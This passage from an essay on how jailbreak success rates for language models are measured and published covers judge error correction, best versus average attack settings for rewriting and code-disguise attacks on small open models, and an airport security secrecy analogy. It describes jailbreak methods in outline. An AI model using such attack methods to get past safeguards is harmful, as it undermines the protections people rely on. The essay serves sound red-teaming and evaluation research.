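Some of the requests in that study were also not clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study reported a success rate above 80% in this category on two OpenAI models, but that rate is weak evidence about safety if many of the answers were acceptable.

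A judge can also make equally safe models look different. If the judge's errors don't depend on the request,

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. This happens if h is 90% and f is 30% for one model, while h is 76% and f is 16% for the other.

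Anyone who knows h and f for each model can correct the error, because the true rate is (measured rate − f) ÷ (h − f). In the example, this gives 50% for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's performance separately for each model and each jailbreak. MLCommons had a similar concern when it made a margin of error a condition of publishing some of its rates.

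### The best setting and the typical one

Many jailbreaks have settings, such as how many times the attacker's software rewrites a request, and researchers often report only the setting that worked best. In May 2026, Maple and colleagues used 100 harmful requests to test two known attacks on small downloadable models. One rewrites requests repeatedly, and the other disguises them in a code.

| Attack and model | Best setting | Average over all settings | Requests that succeeded under at least one setting |
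|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The headline figure is usually the success rate for the best setting. For the code attack on Mistral-7B, that rate is five times the average, but the best setting still fails on 19 of the 100 requests that some other setting could get answered. A developer who blocked only the best setting would leave those 19 requests exposed.

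They propose that researchers publish the rate for every setting they tested, the share of requests that at least one setting broke, and a measure of how unusual the best setting is:

sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) ÷ best rate.

A value near 0 means all the settings work about equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one is exceptional. The code attack on Mistral-7B scores 0.80.

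Both new measures depend on which settings the researchers choose to test. Fifteen of the 36 settings for that attack never worked on Mistral-7B. Excluding them raises the average to 27% and lowers the sensitivity to 0.66, though the attack itself is unchanged. The share of requests broken by at least one setting can rise but never fall as researchers add settings, so it has the same flaw as a rate that counts the best of many tries. The proposal still improves on a single figure if researchers list the settings they tested.

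The full list of rates is also the part that would help an attacker most, because it identifies the best setting. Six of the 36 settings worked on about half the requests or more, so an attacker trying settings at random would find one of those six after about five settings on average. The list saves them perhaps an hour of work. Testers worried about giving even that much help could publish only the average, the sensitivity and the combined share, and send the full list to developers.

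### Who an exaggerated rate misleads

Exaggerated success rates tend to mislead buyers for longer than they mislead attackers who have a jailbreak for a hosted model. If the published rate is 60% and the true rate is 6%, such an attacker can soon discover this by trying the jailbreak. A company that chose a model based on the published rate may not find out for years, since it rarely has the staff to repeat the test.

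An inflated success rate misleads attackers who can't test the method themselves, and they may make attempts that the true rate would have discouraged. Developers may also put effort into blocking an attack that barely works and neglect a more effective one. The one advantage of an inflated rate is that people who would have attacked anyway may waste their time on a poor method.

### Small gains on known attacks

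Even an accurate rate may teach defenders little. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay on ICLR Blogposts, criticizes jailbreak research for becoming "a new sort of ImageNet competition", a reference to the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for higher scores. Many papers take a well-known weakness, such as role-play, and report a slight variation that works 5% more often.

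The essay argues that such papers don't help anyone understand why safeguards fail. It cites as evidence that researchers still test models with GCG, an early automated jailbreak, rather than its slightly better successors. It favours papers that attack defences whose makers claim they are robust, or new kinds of system such as agents. It also argues against papers that slightly change a jailbreak after a developer has blocked it, because researchers already know that blocking a particular jailbreak doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

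A small gain in measured success rate may be due to chance. If two attacks each succeed about 60% of the time, and testers try each on 100 different requests, the measured rates can still differ by 14 percentage points.

One reply from colleagues included in the essay is that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. The author largely agrees but would still send newcomers to more promising problems. Another reply is that systems are getting more robust. The author accepts this too, but attributes most of the progress to closed products with many hidden components, which outsiders find increasingly hard to evaluate.

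Running the same attack on each new model is the natural way to see whether that progress continues, because repeated tests can show a change that a single test can't. This works even if the attack is old and uninteresting, which is a good reason to keep publishing rates for known jailbreaks. That reason doesn't justify most of the papers that the essay criticises, because they test different attacks on the same models. Repeated measurement also requires a stable test, and developers can train their models to pass a test that never changes. A sensible compromise is to keep some requests fixed and secret, and replace the rest.

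### Do published rates get models fixed?

The evidence that publishing a rate leads a developer to fix an AI model is thin. FAR.AI's leaderboard can't show this by itself, because the companies saw an unredacted version before the public did. If Grok 4.5's successor is harder to break, the cause could be the private warning, the public ranking or work that was already under way. Tensor Trust players often changed their defences after a break-in, but they learned of it from their own records, so publicity didn't prompt the changes.

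Better evidence would require knowing when the developer first heard of each weakness, when the rate became public and when the fix arrived. FAR.AI could also run its original 1,500 variants on later models from the same companies. Even if fewer variants worked, the developer might have blocked little beyond those variants.

Airport security offers a case in which most of these dates are known.

### Sixty-seven failures in 70 tests

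On 1 June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). One tester set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The figure came from officials briefed on a classified report by the inspector general, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security. The department oversees the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints.

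The leak seems to have told the TSA nothing new. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the inspector general, John Roth, said the agency's own tests had produced similar results. The department had also begun to respond before the story appeared. Roth (2015) told senators in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had called in the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results. In his own testimony, Peter Neffenger, who took over the TSA that summer, dated the response to late May.

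On the day the story came out, Johnson moved the TSA's acting head, Melvin Carraway, to another job. Associated Press' *Homeland Security chief calls for revised airport screening after report* (2015) reports that Johnson also ordered the agency to revise its procedures, retrain officers and retest equipment across the country. The publicity may well have sped up Carraway's removal, but a private report had been enough to start the changes.

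Private reports had been much less effective before that. Roth complained that his office had reported several of the same failings year after year without the TSA accepting that it needed to fix them. In September 2014, his office found that screening of checked baggage was no better than in 2009, despite more than $550 million of spending. The public summary of that review was three paragraphs long and mentioned "vulnerabilities", but it apparently drew far less attention than the figure of 67 out of 70.

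Rebecca Roering, a TSA inspector, gave a plausible reason for the neglect at a hearing eight days after the leak (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration*, 2016). If passengers waited more than 20 minutes in an ordinary lane, local managers had to report it immediately and explain why, but no performance target depended on how often officers found test weapons. She said the TSA had begun discussing detection rates for bombs only in the previous few weeks, as a direct result of the covert tests.

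By November the agency had retrained every frontline officer. Neffenger told a House committee that officers had been under pressure to clear passengers quickly and hadn't fully understood what their equipment could do (House Oversight Committee, *TSA*, 2017). Several procedures for dealing with alarms had also been inadequate, and he said the agency had corrected them.

It is hard to tell how much better screening became. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that screening had failed more than half of a new round of tests. When they asked their source whether the failure rate was 80%, the answer was "in the ballpark". That would be an improvement on 96%, but the figure comes from one unnamed source and the tests may have differed. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2019) that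 TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them since 2015. By September 2018, the process hadn't formally resolved any of them.

### What the leaked figure left out

ABC News said that "Red Teams" had carried out the tests, and quoted a former TSA head who had once called the agency's own red team "super terrorists". A reader could reasonably have concluded that ordinary criminals would succeed much less often. Roth publicly corrected the report, saying that the testers were auditors from his office with no special knowledge or training, and that they had worked at eight airports, not the dozens ABC reported.

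Roth's correction made the figure more accurate and also more encouraging to an attacker. He refused to confirm the 67 out of 70, but he told the Senate that results had been consistent at every airport. An attacker who believed the leaked number now knew that it didn't depend on expert skill or on picking the right airport, and those two facts may have been more useful than the number itself.

The figure also misled some defenders. In November, Representative John Mica, who had helped write the law that created the TSA, cited it along with a 75% failure rate leaked in 2007 when he argued that private companies should take over the screening. But Roth's team had also tested airports with private screeners, and the results there were similar. The leaked figure therefore did not support Mica's proposal, though nobody could have known that from the headline.

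A success rate should also help attackers most against targets like checkpoints, which they can't safely test and may get only one attempt to pass. Roth's testimony four months after the leak discusses several terrorist plots but links none of them to the figure. The lack of a known link is weak evidence that the leak did no harm. Suppose the leak doubled the yearly chance of an attack through a checkpoint from 2% to 4%. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall from 82% to 66%, so a decade without one would barely help show whether the leak had raised the risk. An attacker encouraged by the figure might also never have said so.

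### The secrecy rule

US law normally keeps such figures from the public. *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (49 CFR Part 1520, 2023) restricts any test of security screeners, the scores of such tests, and performance data from screening equipment to people who need the information for their work. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The TSA gave the results of the 2015 tests stronger protection by classifying them as secret.

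TSA's *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2004), which explains an earlier revision of the rule, warns that attackers could use details of equipment and methods to work out how to defeat them. This is a better argument for hiding a procedure than for hiding a score. The agency also wrote that a procedure normally stays secret after it is replaced, because the new version usually keeps its main elements. A score doesn't carry over in the same way once retraining has changed how well screeners perform.

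The rule is more flexible about ordinary inspections. When the TSA finds a violation at an airport, it withholds the airport's name for 12 months, then releases the name but not the exact location within the airport. During those months it may publish an airline's total number of violations, but not an airport's. The rule already combines delay with pooling, and officials could in principle treat old test scores the same way.

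Officials and legislators disagreed less about the leak than one might expect. TheBlaze (2015) quotes Jeh Johnson as saying it was "not appropriate or prudent to publicly describe" the results. Roth called the secrecy justified, said he was as disturbed as anyone by the leak and began looking for its source. Senator Ron Johnson, who chaired the June hearing, also thought the leak unfortunate, but said that people can't solve a problem unless they acknowledge and describe it. In a hearing record published by the U.S. House of Representatives, one member said the findings "shatter public confidence". This loss of confidence could be a reason to hide the findings, or a sign that the public had been too confident.

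Congress also had grounds to suspect the agency's motives. A year before the leak, the House Oversight Committee (2014) found that the TSA had improperly labelled some information as sensitive in order to avoid releasing it. Testers or developers who withhold a bad success rate invite the same suspicion, even when they sincerely withhold it for security reasons.

Roth gave his classified report to the committees that oversee the TSA, so legislators didn't need a leak to learn the results, but they couldn't show the report to voters. The House Oversight Committee's *Newly Declassified Report Documents TSA's Failure to Address Security Risks* (2019) recounts that when Representative Elijah Cummings and Senator Tammy Duckworth received GAO's classified report in December 2018, they asked for a declassification review so that the public would know how urgently the TSA needed reform.

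The public version, released in April 2019, leaves out the detection rates and describes none of the nine weaknesses. It reports how many were still unresolved and says that the TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work on one. An attacker could infer that some weaknesses had lasted for years, but not what they were or how often an attempt would succeed. Voters could see that the agency was slow to make repairs, which the figure of 67 out of 70 had not shown.
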